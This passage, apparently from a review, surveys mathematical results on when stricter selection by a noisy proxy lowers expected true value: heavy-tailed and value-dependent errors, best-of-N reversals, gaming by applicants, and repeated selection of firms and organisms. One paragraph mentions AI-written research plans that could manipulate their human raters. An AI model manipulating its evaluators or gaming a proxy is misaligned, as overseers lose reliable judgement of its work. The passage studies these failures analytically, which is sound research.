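Suppose again that half the candidates are worth 1 and half 0. The table gives the chance that a candidate with a given score is worth 1 when the error is normal with standard deviation 1, Laplace with scale 1, or t-distributed with three degrees of freedom and scale 1.

| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
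| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Under t-distributed error, the curve peaks at 76%, at a score of 2.3. A selector using a cut-off should set it lower, at 1.7, which takes the top 18% of candidates and gives the highest selected mean, 0.74. Raising the cut-off to 10, which takes about one candidate in 800, lowers that mean to 0.58.

If some milder selection beats random choice and the selected mean returns to baseline as selection gets harder, the mean must fall along the way, which is a reversal. The fall may be slow. Gui and colleagues show that when the error follows a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the advantage over baseline at a high score s is roughly (ν + 1)·Var(V)/s. In best-of-N, the advantage eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), so with three degrees of freedom, halving it takes eight times as many draws.

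They checked the theory by simulating best-of-N for N up to 512, with a uniform true value and six levels of correlation between score and true value. Errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom produced a statistically clear downturn in true value at all six correlations. A higher correlation delayed the downturn and made it smaller but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom no downturn appeared, although the theorem guarantees one at large enough N. The practical risk therefore depends on how far into the tail the selector goes. Mixing a small heavy-tailed component into an otherwise normal error also eventually brings the expected true value back to baseline.

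Heinsalu reaches a related conclusion that needs only an upper limit on true value. If ψ falls steadily beyond some size of error, then above a certain score, any further increase in the score makes the true value less likely to meet any given standard. This holds for any two scores in that region, whereas the earlier constructions rely on a specially chosen pair.

Heinsalu suggests tax records as a possible example, where under-reporting is the error and the lowest declarations are the extreme scores. In the research he cites, the tenth of people who declared the least wealth had more total wealth than the next tenth. This is good evidence that a more extreme score can go with a less extreme true value in practice. It is weaker evidence that this happens when the error is independent, because the same research found that richer people were more likely to hide wealth.

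### Power-law error and how selective to be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study error that follows a power law, meaning that above some minimum size its density is proportional to x^(−β). They assume that β > 3, so that the error has finite variance, and that the true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, expected true value first rises and then falls back towards the baseline of 0.5. Meanwhile, the correlation between score and true value among the selected candidates drops below zero, to as low as −0.5 when β is near 4 and the error is small, and then returns to zero.

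The correlation turns negative because the average overshoot of a power-law error grows in proportion to the error required, so the worst candidates who pass have the highest average scores. Given that such an error exceeds x, its expected size is x·(β − 1)/(β − 2). With β = 3.5 and a cut-off of 3, a candidate worth 1 needs an error of at least 2, and its expected score if it passes is 4.33. A candidate worth 0 needs an error of at least 3, and its expected score if it passes is 5.

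A correlation that merely declines towards zero is compatible with steady improvement, as the normal example showed. A negative one is not. Among candidates above a cut-off t, the covariance between true value and score equals

∫ Pr(U ≥ s | U ≥ t) · (M(s) − M(t)) ds, with s running from t upwards.

If every stricter cut-off gave a mean at least as high as M(t), this integral could not be negative. So if the correlation among the selected candidates is negative, some stricter cut-off must lower their mean.

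El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. They advise against selecting a smaller share of the pool than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and true value in the whole pool. The smallest advisable share is about the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 (they give 49%) and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

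These figures come from an approximation that leaves out constants, and they look too cautious. For β = 4, the selected mean can be calculated directly. At a correlation of 0.9 it runs as follows:

| Share selected | Top 48% | Top 12% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean true value | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Expected value peaks when selecting the top 12%. At a correlation of 0.99, the peak is at about the top 4%, and moving it to the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.9994. If the error follows a power law, stricter selection can therefore lower expected value at ordinary levels of strictness, even with a proxy that most fields would consider excellent.

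El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of log-normal error. Their numerical calculations suggested that expected true value rises, falls and then rises again, but they warned that the computation might be unreliable. Any second rise would have to be temporary, since the score curve returns to baseline when error is log-normal.

### True values without an upper limit

When true value has no maximum, a very high score could come from exceptional true value or from large error, and which is more likely depends on the tails of the two distributions. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain that when both distributions are heavy-tailed, each further unit of true value or error reduces the probability by a smaller factor than the last. A high score therefore nearly always comes almost entirely from whichever of the two has the heavier tail.

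Their main theorem assumes that true value and error are independent and that true value has a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a large threshold about twice as often as a single error does, because one huge error nearly always accounts for the whole sum. Finally, true value must have a tail lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a later paper mostly about training, state this as

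t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Under these conditions the selected mean M(t) returns to the baseline as the cut-off rises.

To prove it, Thomas and Kwa note that a candidate worth v passes a cut-off t with probability Pr(X > t − v), and they divide the candidates into four groups by true value:

- Ordinary candidates all pass with nearly the same probability, because a heavy tail is almost flat over short distances. They keep their original proportions and average out to the baseline.
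- Very bad candidates are rare, and less likely to pass than ordinary ones.
- Good candidates who still need a fairly large error are a negligible part of those who pass, because one huge error is far more likely than two fairly large contributions.
- Candidates good enough to pass almost unaided are rarer than huge errors. Each of them is worth about t or more, however, so they stop mattering to the average only if they are rarer by more than a factor of t.

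The last group is the reason for the condition about a linear factor. Suppose the chance that true value exceeds t falls as t^(−3.5) and the chance that the error does so falls as t^(−3). The error has the heavier tail, but by less than a linear factor. Making the cut-off 100 times higher reduces the share of extraordinary candidates among those selected by a factor of 10. Each is worth about 100 times as much, however, so their contribution to the mean grows tenfold. Stricter selection keeps raising the average even though a selected candidate is increasingly likely to be ordinary. The average may therefore be a poor guide for someone choosing a single candidate.

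El-Mhamdi and Hoang also cover the case where both distributions follow power laws. If true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and true value among the selected candidates approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. Thomas and Kwa get the corresponding result by swapping true value and error in their theorem, which shows that the mean error among the selected candidates returns to the mean error among all candidates. In the earlier example with normal true value and t-distributed error, the expected true value at a score of 10 was only 0.4. Swapping the two distributions raises it to 9.6.

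El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation becomes negative if the error has the heavier power-law tail. They take one constant in their formula to be positive, but it is positive only if the two exponents differ by more than 1, which agrees with Thomas and Kwa's condition. Even then, the correlation can remain positive until selection is extreme. With a density exponent of 7 for true value and 3.5 for the error, and errors 1/256 the size of the variation in true value, the correlation became negative in their calculation only when the selector took fewer than about one candidate in four million.

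If the error is light-tailed enough that the chance of it exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of it exceeding t as t grows, as with normal error, the selected mean grows without limit for any unbounded true value with a finite mean. Thomas and Kwa prove this in the appendix to their post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023). The mean grows because a candidate whose true value is one unit higher has an overwhelming advantage at high cut-offs, so candidates below any given true value eventually make up a negligible part of the selected group. The result does not rule out temporary dips in the mean as the cut-off rises, but log-concave error is enough to guarantee that there are none.

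Thomas and Kwa were considering people who select AI-written research plans by human ratings, and they conclude that the raters' errors should be light-tailed. They also say that independence fails in practice, because ambitious plans probably vary more in quality and are harder to judge. A reader of the post adds that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations, as when a plan manipulates the person rating it, and that independent noise is a poor model of such failures.

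### Why the damage stops at the baseline

If the error is independent of true value, selection by cut-off never gives a lower expected true value than random choice, whatever the error's distribution. The appendix to Thomas and Kwa's post has a short proof, which groups candidates by their error. In the group with error x, the candidates who pass a cut-off t are those with true value at least t − x. Because the error is independent of true value, each group has the same average true value as the whole population, and removing a group's lowest-value members cannot lower its average. So those who pass in any group have at least the population's average true value, and so do all those who pass taken together.

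Another way to put the argument is that a candidate worth v passes with probability Pr(X ≥ t − v), which never falls as v rises. Write π(v) for this probability. Then

M(t) = E[V·π(V)] / E[π(V)] = E[V] + Cov(V, π(V)) / E[π(V)].

Of any two candidates, the one with the higher true value is at least as likely to pass. The covariance therefore cannot be negative, so M(t) ≥ E[V].

The same argument applies to best-of-N selection. If a candidate's error and its rivals' scores are held fixed, the candidate wins exactly when its true value is high enough. The argument also shows that the share of candidates above any given standard is at least as large among those selected as in the pool. In Lagziel and Lehrer's extreme reversals, the expected value ends exactly at the baseline, so no stronger guarantee is possible for independent errors in general.

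The guarantee covers everyone above a cut-off as a group, but candidates with a particular score can still be worse than average. In Milgrom's example about pay, a profit of exactly 1.0 means that the agent made no effort, although mean effort across all ventures is 0.45. A selector who accepts only a chosen band of scores can therefore do worse than one who selects at random.

The limit also clarifies a difference in terminology. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when the correlation among the selected turns negative, which heavy-tailed independent error can cause. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, reserve "strong" for cases where expected true value falls to its minimum. They classify independent heavy-tailed error with a light-tailed true value as weak, because expected true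 value only stays below its maximum. Under their definition, a strong Goodhart's law requires an error that depends on true value.

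## Proofs that harder selection can lower expected value when the error depends on true value

When the error is independent of true value, selection can't do worse than a random pick, because better candidates are always at least as likely as worse ones to clear a cut-off. If the error depends on true value, the chance that a candidate worth v clears a cut-off t becomes

π(v) = Pr(X ≥ t − v | V = v),

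and this can fall as v rises, because worse candidates may be more prone to large errors. When it does, selection can favour worse candidates and leave the selected mean below the baseline. Even normal error that averages zero at every true value can have this effect.

### Error whose spread varies with true value

Suppose half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. All the errors are normal with mean zero, but their standard deviation is 1 for the better candidates and 1.5 for the worse ones. The chance that a candidate is worth 1 then depends on the score as follows:

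| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being worth 1 | 48% | 65% | 69% | 60% | 37% | 12% | 2% |

A candidate worth 1 needs an error of 5 to score 6, which is five standard deviations of its error. A candidate worth 0 needs an error of 6, but its errors vary more, so that is only four standard deviations and far more likely. Expected true value peaks at a score of 1.8, and above 3.5 a candidate is more likely to be worth 0 than 1.

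Gui and colleagues prove a general version for true values with limits at both ends. They let the error be normal with mean zero and a standard deviation σ(v) that varies smoothly with true value. If σ(v) is largest at a single true value, the score curve approaches that value as the score grows, and so does the expected true value of the best-of-N winner as N grows. To see why, take the logarithm of the density of score s among candidates worth v. Apart from a constant, it is

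−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v).

At very high scores the first term outweighs the others, and true value affects it only through the spread. If the spread is constant, the first term is the same for everyone, so the second term determines the outcome, and it favours the best candidates.

The limit can therefore lie anywhere in the range of true values. Harder selection ends up choosing the candidates with the widest spread, whether they are the best or the worst. A spread that grows with the size of the true value, positive or negative, needn't lead to choosing the worst. Gui and colleagues consider a score equal to true value multiplied by a random factor, so that the spread is proportional to |v|. If true values run from −2 to 1, the winner's expected true value tends to −2. If they run from −1 to 1, the spread is equal at both ends, and the second term makes the limit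 1.

In the simulations, true values were uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, so a random pick averaged 0, and the error's spread was about 7.4 times as wide for the worst candidates as for the best. With correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 between score and true value, the winner's average true value peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 draws. The largest fall between the peak and N = 512 was 1.94. Since the peak could not exceed 1.73, the winner at N = 512 was then worse on average than a random pick. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, no fall appeared by N = 512, although the theorem guarantees one eventually. When the best candidates had the widest spread instead, the winner's average true value was still rising at N = 512 for all six correlations.

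At the correlation of 0.8, where best-of-N did fail, the proxy's ranking accuracy was still 83%, which would have given a selector little warning.

### Correct answers against wrong ones

The two-valued example applies naturally to problems with checkable answers. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Their analysis needs only the distribution of scores in each group, so it doesn't assume that the score is true value plus an independent error.

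The effect of a second draw depends on typical scores. If a share p of the answers is correct, and a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one with probability q, then going from one draw to two changes the success rate by p(1 − p)(2q − 1). The second draw helps whenever q is above one half. With very many draws, however, only the upper tails matter. For normal scores, this gives four patterns:

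| Correct answers' mean score | Correct answers' spread | Success rate as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Wider | Rises towards 100% |
| Higher | Narrower | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Lower | Wider | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Lower | Narrower | Falls towards 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean dominates the selected set once selection is hard enough. More generally, Gui and colleagues note that a group with a heavier tail eventually dominates one with a lighter tail, whatever their means and spreads.

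The earlier example follows the second pattern. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If half of all answers are correct, the results are:

| Answers drawn (N) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is correct | 50% | 61% | 65% | 61% | 50% | 21% |

Yano and colleagues estimate where the turn comes. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n) when n is large. Setting this equal for the two groups and solving for n gives

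n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. Halving the spread gap to 0.25 quadruples the exponent, so n* becomes e⁸, or about 3,000. Slightly misjudging the spreads can therefore change the estimate of n* by orders of magnitude.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale, where the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one, and not as the exact optimum. The two can be far apart, although they report that n* agreed well with the observed optimum in their own simulations. In the example with a spread gap of 0.5, the optimum is 5 draws and n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead of 1.5, the optimum is about 30 draws and n* is about 3,000. The winner is then correct 74% of the time at the optimum and 63% at 3,000 draws.

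The gap arises because the decline starts when the score curve turns down, well before the wrong answers catch up. For cut-offs, the crossover is the score at which the same share of each group passes. With a spread gap of 0.5, that score is 3, which is two standard deviations above the mean in both groups, so 2.3% of each passes. The selected answers then have the same mix as the whole pool, and any stricter cut-off does worse than random choice. With a spread gap of 0.25, the crossover is at a score of 5, which only about one answer in 32,000 exceeds.

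The formula also doesn't account for how common correct answers are. Yano and colleagues give a version that replaces n with the expected number of answers in each group and must be solved numerically. In the first example, if half the answers are correct, this doubles n* to about 15. If only 5% are correct, the equation has no solution, because the best wrong score is higher than the best correct score at every n. Best-of-N still beats a random pick when n is small, since q doesn't depend on p.

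### A loss without limit

In these examples, selection can do no worse than the lowest true value in the pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case with no lowest value, in which harder selection lowers expected true value without limit. The error in their case averages zero and has the same variance at every true value.

Every candidate in their example has a negative true value, −h, where h follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The baseline is therefore −1. Half the time the error is a fixed negative number, which offsets the positive errors. The other half of the time it follows a power law, with a chance of exceeding x that is proportional to

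x^−(3 + 1/(1 + h)).

The power law's exponent is 4 for the best candidates and approaches 3 for the worst, so the error has a heavier tail for worse candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang adjust the fixed number and the scale of the power law to keep the error's mean at zero and its variance constant.

Worse candidates are rarer, in proportion to e^(−h), where h measures how bad a candidate is. But their errors have heavier tails, so they are more likely to pass a high cut-off t, with a probability roughly proportional to e^(−log t/(1 + h)). The product of these two factors is largest at h = √(log t) − 1, so the typical selected candidate gets worse without limit as t grows.

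But the decline is extremely slow. Doubling √(log t) requires raising the cut-off t to its fourth power. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, a cut-off of 100 passes only about one candidate in 80 million, and their mean true value is still about −1.9. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that a real selector would suffer enormous losses in this way. It shows, though, that a proxy can be unbiased and equally precise at every level of true value and still be unsafe under strong selection, because the error's mean and variance don't determine its tail.

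El-Mhamdi and Hoang's other example uses a less unusual error. They simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer what it has already shown. The proxy predicts the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds but underestimates how fast the user's tastes shift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting achieved an actual satisfaction of 56,539. The setting with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, achieved an actual satisfaction of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems. The result for a single selected setting also doesn't show how expected value changes as selection gets stricter.

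### Same distributions, different link

Majka and El-Mhamdi study how the relationship between true value and error affects the outcome. Besides the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, they define a benign form, in which true value still rises to its maximum while its correlation with the score among the selected candidates falls to zero.

In their first model, true value and error are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. The score curve is then a straight line:

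G(s) = s·(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If true value varies more than the error does, a + c is always positive, whatever the correlation between them. Harder selection then raises expected true value without limit, so Goodhart's law is benign.

The slope can be negative if the error varies more than true value does. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers expected true value by a quarter of a point. Selecting high scorers then does harm at any strictness, but the selector could easily discover this, because the correlation between score and true value is −0.35 in the whole pool. A jointly normal model can't produce selection that first helps and then fails, because the average error shifts with true value while its spread stays the same, which makes the slope the same at every score.

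Majka and El-Mhamdi find that a negative covariance raises the expected true value at a given score when a is larger than b. But a negative covariance can also lower the mean true value of the selected group. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, changing the covariance from −0.2 to 0.2 lowers the expected true value at a score of 3 from 2.82 to 2.18, but it raises the mean true value of the top-scoring 10% from 1.52 to 1.64 because the scores are more spread out.

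Their second model gives a strong Goodhart's law. True value is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. For a candidate worth v, the chance that the error exceeds x is

exp(−v·((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) for x above η,

where η is the smallest possible error and b now sets the thickness of the tail. Large errors are plausible only for candidates worth almost nothing. Across the whole pool, the errors follow an ordinary power law, with a chance of (η/x)^(b−1) of exceeding x.

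This makes it possible to change the link while leaving both overall distributions alone. Take η = 1 and b = 3, and select the top 0.1% of scores:

| Link between true value and error | Mean true value of the top 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Largest errors among the worst candidates (Majka and El-Mhamdi's model) | About 0.001 |
| No link | About 1.1 |
| Error always rises with true value | About 7.9 |

The baseline is 1 in all three cases. When the error has no link to true value, selection loses nearly all its benefit, as expected from the results on heavy-tailed independent error. In the last case, the error is just as heavy-tailed, but selection is perfect because ranking candidates by score gives the same order as ranking them by true value. The effect of selection therefore can't be predicted just from knowing that a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

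Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that the harm in their model worsens as the error's tail gets lighter, since expected true value falls in proportion to (η/t)^(b−1) as the cut-off t rises. This is true when tails are compared at the same, sufficiently high cut-off. But the share of candidates who pass falls in the same proportion, so the selected mean ends up roughly equal to the share selected, whatever the value of b. A lighter tail only means that a selector reaches this stage at a smaller share, which postpones the harm for someone who fills a fixed number of places.

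### Gaming as dependent error

Gaming can produce the harmful kind of link between error and true value, because worse candidates often have more to gain from inflating a score. A strong applicant would probably pass the exam anyway, so they have little reason to buy the answers. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes gaming as harmful because it turns true negatives into false positives, so people the selector would rightly have rejected get in.

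Willingness to game may also be correlated with low quality. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) gives the example of websites competing for places in search results, where less scrupulous sellers may also cut corners on their products. But the ability to game can also be correlated with high quality. In the paper's college admissions example, well-prepared students may also have better access to test coaching, since both tend to come with a privileged background. Coaching then inflates the better candidates' scores most, which may be unfair but doesn't by itself make selection fail.

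As an example of the harmful case, suppose half the applicants are strong and half are weak. Honest scores average 1 for the strong applicants and 0 for the weak ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. One weak applicant in twenty has bought the answers, which adds 5 points to their score.

| Cut-off | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants admitted | 35% | 21% | 12% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
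| Share of those admitted who are strong | 71% | 73% | 69% | 31% | 3% |

If 2.5% of all applicants cheat, they barely change the quality of those admitted under a lenient cut-off. Under the strictest cut-off, almost everyone admitted is a cheat, and the university would do far better to admit applicants at random.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that an accurate proxy is rarely easy to game, because its accuracy usually reflects a causal connection with the quality in question. For instance, someone who isn't devoted to community service will find it hard to put in long hours of charitable work. This is a good reason to expect less gaming of proxies that are hard to fake, but it is less reassuring when selection is very strict, because a few cheats can then fill most of the places.

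### What a fixed pool leaves out

The calculation about leaked answers assumes that applicants behave the same way whatever the cut-off. If the university announces the cut-off before the exam, its level may affect which applicants cheat.

Suppose anyone can now buy the answers, but the cost and the risk deter all applicants except those whose chance of admission would rise by more than 55 percentage points. At a cut-off of 1, cheating raises a weak applicant's chance by 84 points and a strong applicant's by 50, so only the weak cheat. At a cut-off of 5.5, the gains are 31 and 69 points, so only the strong cheat. A forecast that assumes the same people go on cheating gets the effect of a stricter cut-off backwards:

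| Announced cut-off | Who cheats | Strong share of those admitted | Forecast with cheats unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak applicants | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | Everyone | 54% | 0.2% |
| 5.5 | Strong applicants | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds a similar shift in a model of a firm that screens applicants. A firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't. Unqualified applicants then manipulate their scores less and qualified ones manipulate more, which benefits the firm but burdens qualified applicants. In the version where genuine improvement is feasible, the higher threshold also leads more applicants of both kinds to improve. A fixed pool can't represent that response, because improving changes applicants' true values.

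Assuming a fixed pool can also make selection look safer than it is. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, putting more weight on a score gives people a stronger incentive to manipulate it, which makes the score less informative about quality. A score curve estimated while little depended on the score would then be too optimistic. El-Mhamdi and Hoang criticise testing algorithms on historical data for the same reason. Once deployed, an algorithm can change its users' behaviour, and so the data on which its real performance depends.

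## Simulations of repeated selection among firms and organisms

Markets and breeders select repeatedly. A firm that survives this year's competition must also survive next year's, and only a small fraction of the firms that started survive many rounds. Repeated selection may work like one very strict cut-off or better than one, depending on whether the error persists or changes between rounds.

### Fifty firms with lasting luck

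Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated an industry of 50 firms. Each firm is skilled (worth 1) or unskilled (worth 0) with equal probability. Its performance is its skill plus its luck, which is set on entry, so its performance never changes. In every period, five newcomers replace the five worst performers, and each newcomer has an even chance of being skilled.

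When luck was normally distributed, the share of skilled firms, averaged over 10,000 runs, kept rising. When luck followed a Cauchy distribution (Student's t with one degree of freedom, which has an extremely heavy tail), the share rose at first and then fell back almost to 50%, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

For their proofs, Denrell and colleagues use a simpler version, in which a very large cohort loses its worst tenth each period and nobody joins. The shares of skilled firms among the survivors can be calculated directly:

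| Periods survived | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the cohort remaining | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| Skilled, if luck is normal and lasting | 66% | 75% | 86% | 96% |
| Skilled, if luck is Cauchy and lasting | 61% | 67% | 59% | 50% |
| Skilled, if luck is Cauchy and new each period | 54% | 58% | 67% | 87% |

The fall in the third row depends on the hazard of the luck distribution, which is the density at a given level of luck divided by the chance of exceeding that level. The hazard measures how fast survivors drop out as the bar rises. When the bar is at c, the unskilled firms about to fail have luck of c, and the skilled ones have luck of c − 1. The skilled share therefore falls when the hazard at c − 1 is greater than the hazard at c. For Cauchy luck, the hazard is 0.64 at both 0 and 1, so the skilled share peaks, at 67%, when the bar reaches 1. Above that, the surviving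 unskilled firms tend to have such good luck that they are far above the bar, while a larger fraction of the skilled survivors are just above it.

Denrell and colleagues prove that if the hazard always increases, average skill keeps rising for any distribution of skill. Every log-concave density has a hazard that never falls, but so do some other densities, so a cut-off can be safe even where the score curve dips. They also prove that the skilled share returns to 50% if and only if luck is long-tailed, meaning that luck that exceeds a very high level will almost certainly exceed it by any fixed amount. This agrees with the tail theorems for a single cut-off.

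The decline also appeared when skill was normally distributed, and when firms grew or shrank instead of leaving. It appeared even when newcomers copied the skill of a survivor 90% of the time, but not when they always did. It disappeared if the bar stayed at a fixed level of performance. When luck lasts, a firm that clears a fixed bar once will always clear it, so further rounds don't make selection stricter.

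Average performance rises throughout, so an investor who cares only about present performance loses nothing. The decline matters to someone who wants to copy the survivors' methods, or to predict how they will do in a new business where their old luck doesn't count.

### Repeating a test and taking a new one

If luck lasts, any firm that clears the fiftieth bar would also have cleared the first 49, so surviving all 50 rounds is no more informative than passing one very strict test. If firms draw new luck each round, every round is a separate measurement of skill, because skill helps every time but luck from earlier rounds doesn't carry over. In the simulations with new luck, the skilled share rose steadily even under Cauchy luck, and Denrell and colleagues prove that it does so for any continuous distribution of luck.

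New luck gives a more skilled cohort at some stages but not at others. After ten periods, the cohort with new luck is only 58% skilled, compared with 67% for the cohort with lasting luck. Removing the bottom tenth is a weak test of skill under Cauchy luck, because many of those removed were just very unlucky. With lasting luck, ten rounds of removal add up to one cut-off near the best possible level, whereas with new luck they are ten weak tests that keep adding evidence.

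A selector who can set the strictness of each test can do far better. Suppose luck follows a Cauchy distribution and the selector wants to keep about 0.7% of a large pool. If a single test passes only the top 0.7%, 51% of those kept are skilled. Five successive tests that each pass the top 37.5% of the remaining candidates, with luck drawn anew each time, keep about the same share of the pool, but 97% of those kept are skilled.

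In the random-walk variant, a firm's performance is its skill plus all the luck it has had so far, so the change in performance from one period to the next depends only on new luck. Denrell and colleagues found that the share of skilled firms still eventually declines if selection is strong enough, and they illustrate this by replacing 20% or 35% of firms each period.

In another variant, each firm keeps a fixed fraction of its previous performance and adds new luck, and 35% of firms are replaced each period. The skilled share rose and then fell when firms kept 90% of their performance, but levelled off when they kept 80%. This variant doesn't cleanly test how long luck must last for the skilled share to fall, because skill enters the equation only when a firm is founded and so fades as quickly as the original luck.

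### Whether real luck has this shape

Simulations like these can show that a mechanism works and roughly how many rounds it takes, but they are not evidence that luck in a real industry is heavy-tailed and lasting, because the researchers built those properties into the model.

Denrell and colleagues argue that the assumptions are realistic in some settings. Firm sizes follow a log-normal distribution with a Pareto upper tail, citations to academic papers are also heavy-tailed, and in both cases early success tends to bring more success. But these outcomes combine skill with luck, and if the heavy tails come from skill, strict selection may work well. In their own simulations, average skill kept rising when skill and luck both followed t-distributions.

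They also describe settings where the decline shouldn't occur. The growth rates of firms seem to follow a Laplace distribution, which would produce a plateau instead. The decline also shouldn't occur in tasks where luck cannot make up for a lack of skill. For example, someone who usually runs 100 metres in 15 seconds will never run it in under 10 by luck.

### When the top performers are not the most able

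Denrell and Liu published a related model in 2012, in which success leads to more success. As they summarise it in a later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, the strength of this reinforcement differs between markets, and the people judging the results don't know how strong it is in a given market. An extreme success suggests that reinforcement was strong, and therefore that the result is a poor guide to quality.

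Suppose half of all entrants are skilled and have a 70% chance of winning any given round, while the others have a 50% chance. Everyone plays ten rounds. In half of the markets, the rounds are independent. In the other half, customers all go to whoever wins the first round, so all ten rounds have the same result.

| Number of wins | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an entrant with exactly this many is skilled | 69% | 84% | 93% | 59% |
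| Share skilled among those with this many or more | 67% | 66% | 62% | 59% |

About 98% of the perfect records come from markets where a single round decided everything. Nine wins can only come from a market with independent rounds, where they are good evidence of skill. As in the exam with one careful marker and one careless one, the highest scores come mostly from the less reliable process. If the selector knew which kind of market each entrant came from, a perfect record in a market with independent rounds would mean a 97% chance of skill.

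Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, contrast the 2012 model with James March's earlier models of careers and competition, in which expected merit levels off among the most successful but doesn't fall. They also report data in which it seems to fall. Among 8,297 acts in the US Billboard charts between 1980 and 2008, those that reached positions 22 to 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than 40 to 45. A record label that signed only top-20 acts could therefore expect worse follow-ups than one that also signed acts from just below the top 20. This is a reversal if the label cares about the next single, but chart positions are an imperfect measure of talent.

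Liu and Tsay also cite research finding that the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. This is evidence of a reversal only to the extent that the selector wants cognitive ability.

In more recent work, the fall appears in the middle of the range instead of at the top. In a later paper, Denrell and Liu compare films' sales with their ratings on the Internet Movie Database. For action and adventure films, average ratings rise with sales, then fall, then rise again among the best sellers. They attribute the dip to the large initial push that studios and cinemas give some films. A film that gets this push and still sells only moderately well is probably poor, while a good film without it may sell less. They found no dip for dramas, which open in considerably fewer cinemas. In an exploratory survey, Liu and Tsay found a similar pattern for academic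 papers. Among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, those with more citations could receive fewer votes for impact.

A dip in the middle of the score curve is less of a problem for a selector who takes only the very top scorers, because quality is rising again there. Even at lower cut-offs, a dip does not always cause a reversal.

### Noisy traits in evolution

Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026) found in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* that stronger selection can slow progress even when the error is light-tailed and new in every generation. In their model, an organism's true value is its genotype, represented by a number, and its proxy score is its phenotype, which is the genotype plus random noise. The organisms with the highest phenotypes become parents, and all have the same number of offspring. Each child inherits its parent's genotype,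 changed by a random mutation, and gets its own noise.

In simulations with 100,000 organisms and Laplace-distributed mutations and noise, the average genotype increased at a steady rate. As selection became stricter and fewer organisms became parents, this rate first rose and then fell. Talyigás and colleagues call the regime where the rate rises selection of the fittest and the regime where it falls selection of the luckiest. Normal distributions gave qualitatively similar results.

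Adaptation is slower under very strict selection than under milder selection, but the average genotype does not get worse. The noise is independent of the genotype, so the parents are on average at least as good as the generation they come from, and the effects of mutations average zero. The long-run rate of improvement therefore shows a reversal, but it does not fall below the baseline rate with randomly chosen parents, which is zero.

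The slowdown is consistent with the theorem that stricter selection is safe when the error is log-concave, because that theorem covers only one round. Suppose 100,000 organisms have identical parents, and the noise is twice as spread out as the mutations. If the top 1,000 become parents, their genotypes are on average 1.29 units better than the previous generation's, where one unit is the average size of a mutation. If only the top organism becomes a parent, the expected improvement is 1.33 units, so stricter selection is slightly better within this generation.

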